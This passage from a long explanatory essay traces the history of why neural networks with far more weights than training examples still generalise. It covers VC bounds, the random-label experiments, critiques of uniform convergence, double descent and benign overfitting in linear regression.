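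Networks with many layers were especially hard to train. LeCun recalled in the interview with Mitchell that he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio long believed such networks needed a separate round of training for each layer. They later found that a different kind of unit and a few other adjustments made this unnecessary. Until then, anyone who trained all the layers of a deep network together was likely to get disappointing results, whatever they thought about capacity.

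A corporate breakup unrelated to learning theory also led one of the strongest groups in the field to stop working on neural networks. When AT&T split itself up in 1996, the engineers who had turned LeCun's networks into commercial cheque readers went to one company, the researchers stayed with another, and a third got the patents. LeCun then worked mainly on compressing scanned documents until about 2001.

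The theorists at AT&T also did not treat neural networks and support vector machines as opposed. An abstract from its laboratories, *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition in Large Data Sets*, groups both as gradient-based learning methods. LeCun, Bengio and Vapnik are among its five authors.

Slow computers and small datasets probably mattered most, because they kept large networks from clearly outperforming other methods. Researchers could therefore choose among similarly accurate methods based on convenience and mathematical taste, both of which favoured support vector machines. The capacity argument and the lack of guarantees about training both contributed to that taste, but nobody at the time ran a survey that would show how much each mattered.

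### Learning curves below the bounds

The evidence against the rule about counting weights was public throughout this period. In 1995 Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, wrote reflections on the papers he had refereed for NIPS. His open questions included why networks with so many parameters don't overfit and why training doesn't end in a poor local minimum. He treated the success of large networks as a known fact that needed explaining.

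One way to look for an explanation was to measure how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. Cohn and Tesauro did this in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, using invented tasks so that they could generate as many examples as they needed. In one task, the network had to report whether more than half of its 50 inputs were 1. In another, the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1, and the network had to report whether their sum exceeded 25. Both tasks used the same kind of network, without hidden units, so the VC dimension was the same. For a network that fits all m of its training examples, the VC bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves the bound.

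Cohn and Tesauro trained twenty networks at each of 24 training-set sizes, from 40 examples to 500, and tested each network on 2,048 new examples. When the inputs were 0s and 1s, the error fell exponentially. This means that if some number of examples cuts the error from 100% to 10%, twice as many cut it to 1%, rather than the 5% expected from a 1/m pattern. With real-valued inputs, the error closely followed the 1/m pattern and stayed within a small constant factor of one of the theoretical bounds. They repeated the comparison with harder tasks and three hidden units and again found one fast curve and one slow one, although the evidence for the fast curve was less clear.

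Cohn and Tesauro found that two tasks with the same VC dimension can differ enormously in difficulty, so the dimension alone does not determine the error. But they also concluded that worst-case bounds might be more relevant to typical performance than people had realised. Their largest networks had only about 85 weights and mostly learned from more examples than that, so the experiment didn't test overparameterised networks.

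Physicists had a possible explanation for the fast curves. The simple bound for a finite set of rules treats all wrong rules as equally likely to fit the examples. In a long 1992 paper, Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby used methods from statistical mechanics to account for how many rules there are at each level of error. The idea works well for a single threshold unit with N weights, each either +1 or −1, that learns from P random inputs labeled by another unit of the same kind. Nearly all of the 2^N possible rules have about half their weights wrong, and so get about half their answers wrong. Each of these rules has a probability of only about 2^(−P) of fitting all P examples. Once P is larger than N, probably none of them still fits.

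Rules with a quarter of their weights wrong give a wrong answer one time in three. There are about e^(0.56N) of them, and each fits P examples with probability (2/3)^P, so when P passes about 1.39N, probably none of them still fits every example. Rules with about 15% of their weights wrong are the last to be eliminated, at about P = 1.45N. Beyond that point, if N is large, a unit that fits its training examples has almost certainly found the exact rule, which gives it zero test error. A calculation that used the full count of 2^N rules at every error rate, instead of the number of rules with that error rate, would guarantee only that the test error is below 38% at the same point.

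This argument needs a gap between the perfect rule and the other rules that fit the data. Weights that can take any value can be almost right, so the error usually shrinks gradually. Cohn and Tesauro's networks had such weights, and they reported no evidence of a gap, even where the error fell exponentially, in the journal version of their work, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992). The physicists had shown that typical behaviour can be far better than the worst case, but they had not explained these curves.

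Kowalczyk and Ferra proved a similar point for networks with hidden layers. They considered data that lie close to a curve winding through the space of inputs. Along such a curve, a network of threshold units can switch between its two answers only a limited number of times, and this limit depends on w, the number of weights leading into the first hidden layer. If the network fits αw examples, and the correct answer is the same everywhere, the highest test error it can have is about

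(1 + ln 2α) / 2α

in very large networks. With five examples per weight this is 33%, and with twenty it is 12%. The bound based on VC dimension stays at 100% for any fixed number of examples per weight, because the VC dimension of these networks grows faster than w. It depends on the most troublesome set of points anywhere in the space, and this source of data never supplies such a set. The example is artificial, and even here the formula gives no guarantee with fewer than half as many examples as weights. It does prove that a vacuous VC bound and a low test error can go together in a multilayer network.

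### Oversized networks that predicted well

Some engineers had trained networks that broke the rule. Caruana and colleagues trace the first report of this to Martin and Pittman, who wrote in 1991 that their work on hand-printed letters and digits gave "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting capacity helped. By 1994, speech researchers were using networks with up to 1.5 million weights. According to Lawrence and colleagues, speech recognition experiments also suggested that it was better to choose too many parameters and stop training at the right moment.

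In their own experiments with teacher and student networks, the students with the lowest average test error were also larger than the teacher, which had 10 hidden units. With 2,000 training examples, the best students on average had 40 hidden units. With 200 examples, every student had more weights than examples, from 221 to 1,101, and the best on average had 30 hidden units and 661 weights. All of these students did rather poorly, but networks smaller than the teacher did even worse.

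Lawrence and colleagues then trained networks to recognise ten people from photographs of their faces, using five pictures of each person for training and five others for testing. The smallest network had 7,810 weights and the largest had 18,210, or 364 for every training picture. The largest network had the lowest error on both the training and the test pictures. They used no weight decay and held back no pictures to decide when to stop training. Training all the networks for twice as long changed little.

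With only 50 test pictures, a single mistake changes the error rate by two percentage points, so the exact ranking of the networks means little. The result is still hard to reconcile with a rule under which even the smallest network was 156 times too large. Lawrence and colleagues thought larger networks did better because they were easier to train, and expected the advantage to vanish if small networks could reach their best weights. They still recommended looking for the solution with the fewest parameters. They also cited experiments by Müller and colleagues in which networks with up to 256 weights overfitted badly when examples were few. Nobody could yet predict which oversized networks would generalise well.

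To find the reason, Caruana and colleagues started with the classic demonstration of overfitting, using 21 points from a sine curve with random errors added. A polynomial of degree 20 fitted the points well but predicted badly between them. A network with 50 hidden units approximated the true curve well, even though it had 151 weights, about seven for every point.

Next they trained networks on seven problems, including pronouncing English words, controlling a robot arm and steering a car from camera images. The training sets had only 100 to 1,000 examples, and the networks had 2 to 800 hidden units, or roughly 500 to 100,000 weights. They used early stopping, keeping the weights from the point in training when the error on examples not used for training was lowest. On four of the seven problems, the largest networks did no worse than smaller ones. On the other three they did slightly worse,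 and confirming the difference took many repetitions. Making a network a little too small usually hurt its performance more than making it far too large.

To see why, they followed a network with 800 hidden units as it learned to pronounce words. At each stage they compared its answers with those of the best networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units. The large network's answers most closely matched those of the 10-unit network first, then the 25-unit network, and so on in order of size. It learned simple solutions before complicated ones, so stopping its training early gave roughly what a smaller network would have learned.

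Defenders of the old view could fairly reply that early stopping limits capacity, much like the nested families in Vapnik's structural risk minimisation. They would then have to accept that the number of weights doesn't measure the capacity of a network as people actually train it. These experiments still don't show that interpolation is harmless, because a network whose training stops early usually doesn't fit every example.

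The training method also mattered. On one artificial problem, Caruana and colleagues replaced ordinary training with conjugate gradient, a faster method that makes better use of the shape of the error function. With the same networks and data, conjugate gradient reached a lower training error but overfitted much more. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997), in *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, had already suggested that "improved" training methods might perform worse. Caruana and colleagues also noticed that ordinary training tended to end with smaller weights. It starts from small weights and needs many steps to build up large ones, and a network with small weights can produce only fairly smooth functions.

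### The size of the weights

A theorem about small weights already existed. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important …*, considered networks with ℓ layers of smooth units in which the magnitudes of the weights leading into any one unit add up to at most A. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the bound has the form

test error ≤ error estimate + (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √[(log n) / m],

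where m is the number of training examples, n is the number of inputs and c is a constant. The error estimate is closely related to the squared error on the training examples. The number of weights appears nowhere. A network with a million hidden units has the same bound as one with ten, provided that A is the same and both fit the data equally well.

Bartlett's theorem gave theorists a good reason to stop judging networks by their number of weights. Caruana and colleagues quote his observation that neural networks often succeed with training sets "considerably smaller than the number of weights". The theorem also fits their finding that the training method that produced smaller weights generalised better, and it supports the weight decay that Vapnik had proposed.

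The new bound estimated the error no better than the old one. For a network with two layers and 256 inputs, trained on the postal network's 9,840 examples, the added term is 2.4 percentage points if A is 1 and c is set to 1 for illustration. If A is 10, the term is about 2,400 points, because it is proportional to the cube of A. The weights into a unit with 257 inputs add up to 10 in magnitude when they average only 0.04. With three layers the term is proportional to the sixth power of A, so doubling the weights multiplies it by 64. Bartlett had identified a quantity that can matter more than the number of weights, but his formula greatly exaggerates its effect in most practical networks.

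In the mid-1990s, Radford Neal studied what happens to a neural network as its number of hidden units, H, grows to infinity. He used Bayesian statistics, which averages the predictions of all possible sets of weights, giving more influence to those that fit the data and seemed plausible beforehand. Before seeing the data, Neal treated the weights as random and made the typical output weight shrink in proportion to 1/√H. The network's output is then a sum of many small independent terms. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a bell curve as H grows, and the whole network approaches a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting smooth curves. The method still works in this limit, and Neal argued that there was no reason to use a smaller network just because the dataset was small.

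Bartlett's theorem can't account for this. With H output weights of typical size 1/√H, the magnitudes add up to about √H. As H grows, this sum increases without limit and his bound becomes vacuous, while Neal's network converges. Averaging over all possible weights was also slow, and most engineers continued to train a single network. By the late 1990s there were at least two mathematical reasons to think a huge network could generalise, but neither gave a realistic error rate for the networks that engineers trained.

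The best results in handwriting recognition soon came from networks that broke the rule. In 2003 Simard and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 800 hidden units on 50,000 MNIST images, without weight decay or distorted copies of the images. The network had more than 630,000 weights, about thirteen for every image, and misread 1.6% of the test images. By Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb, a network that size would have needed about 40 million training images to reach that error rate.

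Their best network shared weights between different parts of the image, as the postal network had, and misread 0.4%, the lowest error rate on MNIST that they knew of. It had about 130,000 weights, more than the number of original training images. The imaginary researcher of 1995 was 90% confident that no network with more weights than training examples would hold such a record by the end of 2005, so his forecast would have failed more than two years before that deadline. He could have disputed the result, though, because the network had also trained on artificially distorted copies of the images, and his forecast didn't specify whether those counted as examples.

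## 2006 to 2019: large networks succeed and the bounds are tested

In 2012 a neural network with about fifty weights for every training image won an annual contest in image recognition. The contest used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that paid workers had labelled over the web. Entrants got 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and a program was wrong about an image if the correct category was not among its five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that a version of their network, which had 60 million weights, reached an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

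Under the rule of ten examples per weight, a network of that size needs 600 million images, five hundred times as many as it had. Baum and Haussler's version requires fewer examples if one accepts more errors, but at an error of 15.3% it still requires about 390 million. By the folklore estimate of 1.5 bits per weight, the network could also store 90 million bits, more than enough to memorize the labels of all the training images, which contain only about 12 million bits.

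Krizhevsky and colleagues, who designed the network, had made a similar calculation. They wrote that each label supplies about ten bits of constraint, which is too little to learn so many weights "without considerable overfitting". To limit this, they trained on random patches of each photograph and on mirror images of the patches, which made the training set 2,048 times larger. They also varied the colours. In two of the last three layers they used dropout, which switches off each unit with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. Without dropout the network overfitted substantially. The first five layers also shared weights across the image, as those of the postal network had.

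The old rule could therefore still be defended, because counting every patch as an example gives about 2.5 billion examples, or forty per weight. That count is generous, since two patches of one photograph are nearly the same picture. But the contest alone couldn't show that the surplus weights were harmless, because that required a test without the precautions.

### More units after a perfect fit

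For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained networks with one hidden layer, without weight decay or dropout, until the networks made no mistakes on the training set. One series used 50,000 MNIST digits, shrunk to 100 pixels each. A network with 32 hidden units, or 3,520 weights, could already fit every training image. Test error kept falling as units were added beyond 32, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the images, at about 455 units. If the number of weights controlled overfitting, test error should have risen after 32 units, because more units can't improve a perfect fit. The pattern was the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

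Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks overfitted more but also came closer to the true rule, which would hide the overfitting. They trained a network with only four hidden units on all the digits, including the test images, and then changed every label that disagreed with its output. This made four hidden units enough to represent the true rule exactly, so larger networks had no advantage in representing it. Test error still fell as they added units, even after training error had reached zero. They then replaced 5% of the labels with random ones, to give the large networks some noise to fit, and again found no significant overfitting. Both checks used only 2,000 training images.

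They also tried conjugate gradient, the faster training method that had overfitted badly in one of Caruana and colleagues' experiments, but it made almost no difference. They wrote that most of the ways a large network can fit its training data perfectly would predict terribly, so training must somehow lead to the better ones.

### Training on random labels

If training leads to good fits, perhaps it can produce only fairly simple functions, whatever a large network's weights could represent in principle. The network's real capacity would then be small, and the classical theory would apply after all. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training networks on images with random labels, so that there was no rule connecting image to label for them to learn.

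They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and replaced every label with a random one. They trained each of four networks twice, once with the true labels and once with the random ones. Two were scaled-down versions of successful designs for images, Inception and AlexNet (the 2012 winner). The other two were fully connected, with one and three hidden layers. Each network had between 24 and 35 weights per image. The table gives the results for training without weight decay, dropout or altered copies of the images.

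| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0.0% | 89.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly. On new images they did no better than guessing, which gives an error of 90% with ten categories. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings to make memorising easier. They reported that memorising the random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The retrospective *The paper that killed deep learning theory* puts that factor at between 1.5 and 3.5.

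The networks also fitted the training data when the experimenters shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffled each image differently, or replaced the images with random noise. They began to fit noise sooner than random labels on real photographs, possibly because two patches of noise differ more than two photographs of cats do. When the experimenters randomised only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the networks were learning the real pattern while memorising the random labels.

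Networks could also memorise a much larger dataset. A full-sized Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels, drawn from 1,000 categories, on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. With dropout and weight decay, it still learned 91.2%.

Theorists already knew that large networks can represent fits to random labels, and Zhang and colleagues gave a short proof that one hidden layer and about 102,000 weights are enough for their CIFAR-10 images. The new finding was that ordinary training finds these fits quickly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if training confined a network to a simple family of functions, the random labels would have caused a high training error. They caused almost none, so the family is not simple, yet the same network predicts well when trained on true labels.

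How well a large network predicts without regularisation depends on the network and the task. Zhang and colleagues, who used the term for weight decay, dropout and altered copies of the data, wrote that regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap between training and test error. This is fair for the small Inception network on CIFAR-10, where removing regularisation raised test error only from 11.0% to 14.3%. On ImageNet, removing it raised the error of the full-sized network's first guess from 22% to 40%, while training error was below 1%. A gap of nearly forty points is overfitting by any ordinary standard, and the fully connected networks in the table have gaps of almost fifty. But a theory that surplus weights prevent useful prediction also has to explain why the unregularised ImageNet network, when allowed five guesses, had an error of 19.6%,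 well below the 26.2% of the 2012 runner-up.

The puzzle also arises outside neural networks. Zhang and colleagues fitted all the MNIST training labels exactly with a kernel method, a relative of the support vector machine, by solving one large system of linear equations. The method misclassified 1.2% of the test digits, and regularisation did not reduce that error rate.

### One bound for two very different runs

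Zhang and colleagues had in effect carried out the thought experiment in which somebody labels the pictures by tossing a coin. Suppose a bound adds to the training error a term that depends only on the family of models, the number of examples and the required confidence. That term must be at least 90 percentage points to cover the small Inception network's 90% test error on random labels. The term is the same for the run with true labels, where the test error was 14%, so no definition of it can bring the bound close to the test error in both runs.

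VC dimension leads to bounds of this form. So does Rademacher complexity, a later measure that theorists had hoped would be more realistic because it takes the actual training inputs into account. For yes-or-no questions, with answers written as +1 and −1, it is

R = average over random labels σ of the largest value of (1/n)·Σ σᵢh(xᵢ),

where the largest value is over all rules h in the family. If the family can match random labels only slightly better than chance, R is close to 0. If it can match them perfectly, R is 1, its maximum, and the bound is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues had more or less measured R, and found it close to 1. They applied the same reasoning to uniform stability, which measures how much a training method's results can change when one example changes. It belongs to the method and ignores the labels, so it too must be the same for both runs.

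The argument does not necessarily apply to a quantity that depends on the trained weights, because training on random labels produces different weights. Theorists soon proposed bounds that divide some measure of the size of the trained weights by the square root of the number of examples and by the margin, which is how far the correct answer's score is above the next best. A 2026 sequel to the retrospective, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes this work and notes that networks trained on real labels did tend to have smaller weights and larger margins than those trained on random labels.

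### Why uniform convergence can fail for a good classifier

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how the new bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Doubling the number of images cut test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by about 60%, because the measures of weight size grew faster than the square root of the number of examples. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, meaning more images per training step. The old bounds based on counting weights are enormous, but they shrink as the training set grows.

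Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to uniform convergence, the requirement that training and test error be close for every rule in the family at once. They proved this with an example simple enough to work through by hand.

There are m training examples, each labeled +1 or −1. Each input has a few numbers that carry a signal and a great many that are pure noise, with an average of zero. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 if the total is positive. Training takes one step per example, adding the example to the weights if its label is +1 and subtracting it if its label is −1. The signals reinforce one another in the weights and the noise does not, though a trace of each example's noise remains.

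With the sizes that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the signal contributes about 4 to the score of an input whose label is +1. If the input is new, its noise is unrelated to the noise stored in the weights. With a thousand noise numbers for every training example, this noise typically shifts the score by about 1 in either direction, so the score is almost always positive, which is correct. If the input is a training example, its noise matches the noise that training on it stored in the weights. This adds another 32, and the score of about 36 is also correct. Reversing the sign of every training example's noise, while keeping the signal and label the same, changes the score to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

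Because the noise is symmetric around zero, the altered set is as typical a sample from the source as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If it excludes at most a quarter of all samples, then at least half the time it excludes neither the original set nor the altered one, so it must cover some such pair. The classifier trained on the original set has a test error near zero but an error of 100% on the altered set. The largest gap between test error and sample error in the family is therefore nearly 100 points, which makes the bound nearly vacuous.

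Theorists could usually hope to improve a bound by excluding from the family any classifiers that training never picks. That does not help here, because the argument still holds when the family contains only classifiers that training does pick, all of which have very small test errors.

In a second example, a neural network with 100,000 hidden units had to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, because the boundary it had learned bulged around each training point far enough to reach the other sphere. They conjectured that large networks learn boundaries that are simple overall but complicated close to the training data. These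 complications make the bound useless but rarely affect a new example.

They acknowledged that the result covers only networks trained without weight decay or similar protections, and only two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. In their example, the error on the sample is high and the test error is low, so the gap is harmless. The result would not apply to a bound that limited only how far test error can exceed training error. But they knew of no existing technique that is truly one-sided, and according to *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, later attempts have had little practical success.

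Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* that uniform convergence can still be useful in bounding the gap between training and test error. They conceded that in examples like these no family containing the trained model has a tight two-sided bound, and proposed applying the bound to a stand-in model instead. For linear regression with more weights than examples, the stand-in is the model that the same method would have produced if the training labels had contained no noise. Uniform convergence limits the stand-in's gap, and separate calculations account for how its training and test errors differ from those of the real model.

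Another reply changes which models the bound has to cover. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) studies a different linear problem and proves that ordinary uniform convergence fails there, but succeeds when restricted to models that have small weights and fit the sample exactly. Under this restriction, the altered set in Nagarajan and Kolter's example would no longer be a counterexample, because the classifier trained on the original set doesn't fit it. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extended the approach to a broad class of linear regression problems with bell-curve inputs.

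These replies make the technique work for linear models, where theorists can check the answer by calculating it in other ways, but they don't provide a tight bound for an ordinary deep network. Nagarajan and Kolter proved only that the technique fails in constructed cases, so the "may" in their title is accurate. None of this contradicts the classical theorems. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a condition that is necessary for learning in general need not explain one method's success on one source of data.

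### Double descent

Experiments with ever larger networks seemed to contradict the textbook U-shaped curve, which many people had seen in their own results. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that both patterns belong to one longer curve, which they named double descent. As a model grows, test error falls and then rises, as in the textbooks. It peaks at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training example. Past the threshold it falls again, often below its earlier low.

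Their clearest example used 10,000 MNIST digits and a network whose hidden units had fixed random weights, so only the output weights were trained. With 10,000 hidden units, the network could barely fit the training data, and it was useless at classifying new digits. With more units, it became much more accurate and beat the best of the smaller networks. Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for networks in which all the weights were trained, and for random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees.

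The curve through the ten spring readings has ten parameters, so it is exactly at the threshold, as is the degree-20 polynomial that Caruana and colleagues drew through 21 points. Such demonstrations make overfitting vivid by using the worst possible number of parameters, and they don't show what happens with more. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the data, and it has to bend to fit every error in them. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training may find a smoother fit.

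In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the pattern in the networks practitioners used. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, from very narrow up to its usual size and trained each version for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10. When 15% of the labels were deliberately wrong, test error peaked clearly at the widths that could just fit the training set, and the standard width lay well beyond that peak. Without wrong labels, the peak shrank to a plateau. A peak appeared even with the original labels on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and in transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained to translate between languages.

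Longer training or more data, as well as a change in size, can bring a network to the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it gets training error close to zero. Longer training raises this number, so a large network can pass through the peak while it trains, with test error falling, rising and falling again. More data can also raise test error, because a network that easily fits a small dataset may only just fit a larger one, which moves it back to the peak. Some of their translation networks did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

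Their general hypothesis is that greater complexity lowers test error except in a critical region, where the effective complexity is close to the number of examples. They admitted they couldn't say how wide this region is, or how small the training error must be to count as zero. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because an experiment that finds no peak in test error may only have tried the wrong sizes.

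Researchers had observed double descent about thirty years before it got its name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a letter to the journal that had published Belkin and colleagues' paper, lists earlier sightings. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues found the pattern in experiments with a linear method on artificial data, varying the number of examples rather than the size of the model. In 1990 Opper and colleagues derived it mathematically for very large linear models, with the error peaking where the number of examples equals the number of parameters. Duin and Skurichina showed in 1998 that adding features made of random numbers can improve a classifier at the peak, and in 2000 Duin published curves for real data that look much like the later ones.

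Physicists and specialists in pattern recognition had therefore seen test error fall beyond the threshold while the rule about counting weights was still conventional wisdom. Most of their examples were linear, and nobody seems to have applied the finding to neural networks. Support vector machines, the popular alternative to neural networks, would not have revealed the pattern either. Loog and colleagues note that the linear version showed no peak in Duin's experiments.

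Common precautions such as early stopping and weight decay also remove the peak, because they keep a model from fitting the last few noisy examples. Belkin and colleagues thought this was one reason so few people had noticed double descent. Averaging several networks reduces error most near the threshold. Clean labels weaken the peak, and *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) varied the label noise and concluded that a peak is not universal in deep learning. Experiments can also miss the peak if the network sizes they test are too far apart, which may be why Neyshabur and colleagues saw no rise in error with 5% random labels. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies that plot language models' error against their size, perhaps because of standard practices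 like these precautions.

The number of weights does not determine where the threshold lies. Belkin and colleagues expected it where the number of weights equals the number of examples times the number of categories, which is over a billion for ImageNet. They suggested that many ImageNet networks were smaller than this and that the textbook curve still described them. That would include the 2012 winner, which had 60 million weights. But the Inception network that memorised 95.2% of the random ImageNet labels had about 25 million weights, and Neyshabur and colleagues' smallest network with a perfect fit had 3,520, where the formula gives 500,000. The formula gives the number of weights a network needs to produce an exact number for every category. To get a label right, a network only has to give the correct category the highest score, which can take far fewer weights.

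## 2018 to 2026: why large networks generalise, and where the old inference broke

Past the interpolation threshold, test error depends on which of the many exact fits the training method produces. For linear regression, mathematicians can calculate that fit and how well it will predict.

### The smallest exact fit

Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a correct answer of 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example exactly. The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all do, but for a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 they predict 5, 3 and 1.

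The usual way to train such a model is gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest. With one example, each step is proportional to the remaining error times the inputs. If the weights start at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.1, the first prediction is 5 too low, and the first step adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2). That gives weights of (0.5, 1) and a prediction of 2.5. The second step gives (0.75, 1.5) and a prediction of 3.75. Every step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, 2).

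This is the exact fit with the smallest weights, if size means the sum of their squares. Every exact fit has the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t) for some number t, and its squares add up to 5 + 5t², which is smallest when t is zero. Lafon and Thomas prove the general result. If a linear model has more weights than examples, and no example is a combination of the others, gradient descent from zero with small enough steps converges to

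w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where X has one row of inputs per example and y lists the correct answers. This is the minimum-norm solution, the smallest of all the exact fits. In the example XXᵀ is 1² + 2² = 5, so the formula gives (1, 2) × 5/5.

The method reaches small weights because of where it starts and because every step is a multiple of (1, 2), without any explicit rule favouring them. From (4, −2), which also predicts 0 for the training example, the same steps would end at (5, 0). A tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called an inductive bias.

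### Hiding a wrong label

Now suppose each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and equals the correct label. Each input also has 10,000 weak features, which are +0.01 or −0.01 at random, independently of the label. One of the 100 training examples is mislabelled. With 10,001 weights, the model can fit all 100 labels, including the wrong one.

The smallest exact fit puts a weight of about 0.97 on the strong feature, because this keeps the weights small while fitting the other 99 labels. The squares of the weights add up to about 5, compared with about 100 for a fit that uses the weak features alone. The weak features make up the difference between the strong feature's contribution and each label. If the mislabelled example has a strong feature of +1 and a label of −1, the strong feature contributes +0.97, so the weak features have to contribute −1.97, or about −0.0002 from each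 of the 10,000.

On a new input the weak features have different random signs, so most of these contributions cancel. Together they typically shift the prediction by only about 0.02 in either direction from 0.97 or −0.97, so its sign is almost certainly right. The model has memorised the wrong label with almost no effect on its other predictions. With only 99 weak features, the model would be exactly at the interpolation threshold, where fitting the wrong label may require very large weights that distort the prediction for every new input.

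Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when interpolation is harmless for linear models in general. They describe the inputs by their variance in each of many uncorrelated directions, from the strongest to the weakest: λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on. Scale the inputs so that λ₁ is 1. Two quantities then measure how many weak directions remain after the k strongest:

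r(k) = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

R(k) = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining directions are equally strong, both quantities are simply the number of them. Let k* be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least b times the number of examples n, where b is a constant. Overfitting is benign if, as n grows,

r(0)/n → 0, k*/n → 0 and n/R(k*) → 0.

In words, the total variance must be small compared with the number of examples, so that the weak features don't obscure the real pattern. The strong directions must be few compared with the number of examples. The weak directions must far outnumber the examples and not be too unequal, so that the noise can spread out across them. For the mislabelled example, the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 (if b is no more than 100). Label noise increases the prediction error by the variance of the noise times (k*/n + n/R(k*)), up to constant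 factors.

Interpolation does harm when any of these conditions fails. If the weak features were ten times larger, r(0)/n would be about 1 and the weight on the strong feature would drop to about 0.49, so the predictions would have the right sign but be about half as large as they should be. If there are exactly as many equally strong directions as examples, the noise adds an error that persists however much data there is. Bartlett and colleagues also found that benign overfitting is rare when the inputs have infinitely many directions with fixed variances. It doesn't happen when the variances fall as 1/k², and it needs an extra logarithmic factor when they fall as 1/k. Benign overfitting is much more common when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

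Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call overfitting "tempered" when it clearly hurts but leaves the predictions roughly right, and "catastrophic" when the model fits the training data exactly but is wrong nearly everywhere else, as at the peak of double descent. To illustrate the difference between small and large models, they fit curves to noisy data with Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. In the usual scaling, the high-degree polynomials are the weaker features, so the exact fit with the smallest coefficients uses the low degrees as much as possible. The test error depended heavily on the number of polynomials below the interpolation threshold, but any large number above it did about equally well. The error there depended instead on how quickly the features weakened with degree, and a wide range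 of settings worked.

### What carries over to deep networks

The output of a deep network is not a linear function of its weights, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. They come closest to applying when a network is extremely wide and its random initial weights are suitably chosen. In this case, which theorists call the lazy regime, the weights barely change during training, and the output is nearly a linear function of those changes. Lavie and colleagues write that the lessons of linear regression carry over to this regime almost unchanged. Bartlett and colleagues were more cautious about their own theorem, which assumes inputs built from independent components. The features of a lazy network are not built that way. They also called the lazy regime somewhat unrealistic and described extending their results to deep networks as an important open problem.

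Networks in practice often work in what is called the rich regime, where training changes the features. The 2026 forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* notes that networks of ordinary width have outperformed their lazy equivalents. It also describes mean-field theory, a different way of letting the width grow to infinity in which the weights move far enough to learn features. Greg Yang extended this approach to deep networks in his Tensor Programs papers and used it to derive a method for tuning training settings on a small network and reusing them on a large one. That is a practical success for theory, but the post's author doesn't think it explains why overparameterised networks generalise.

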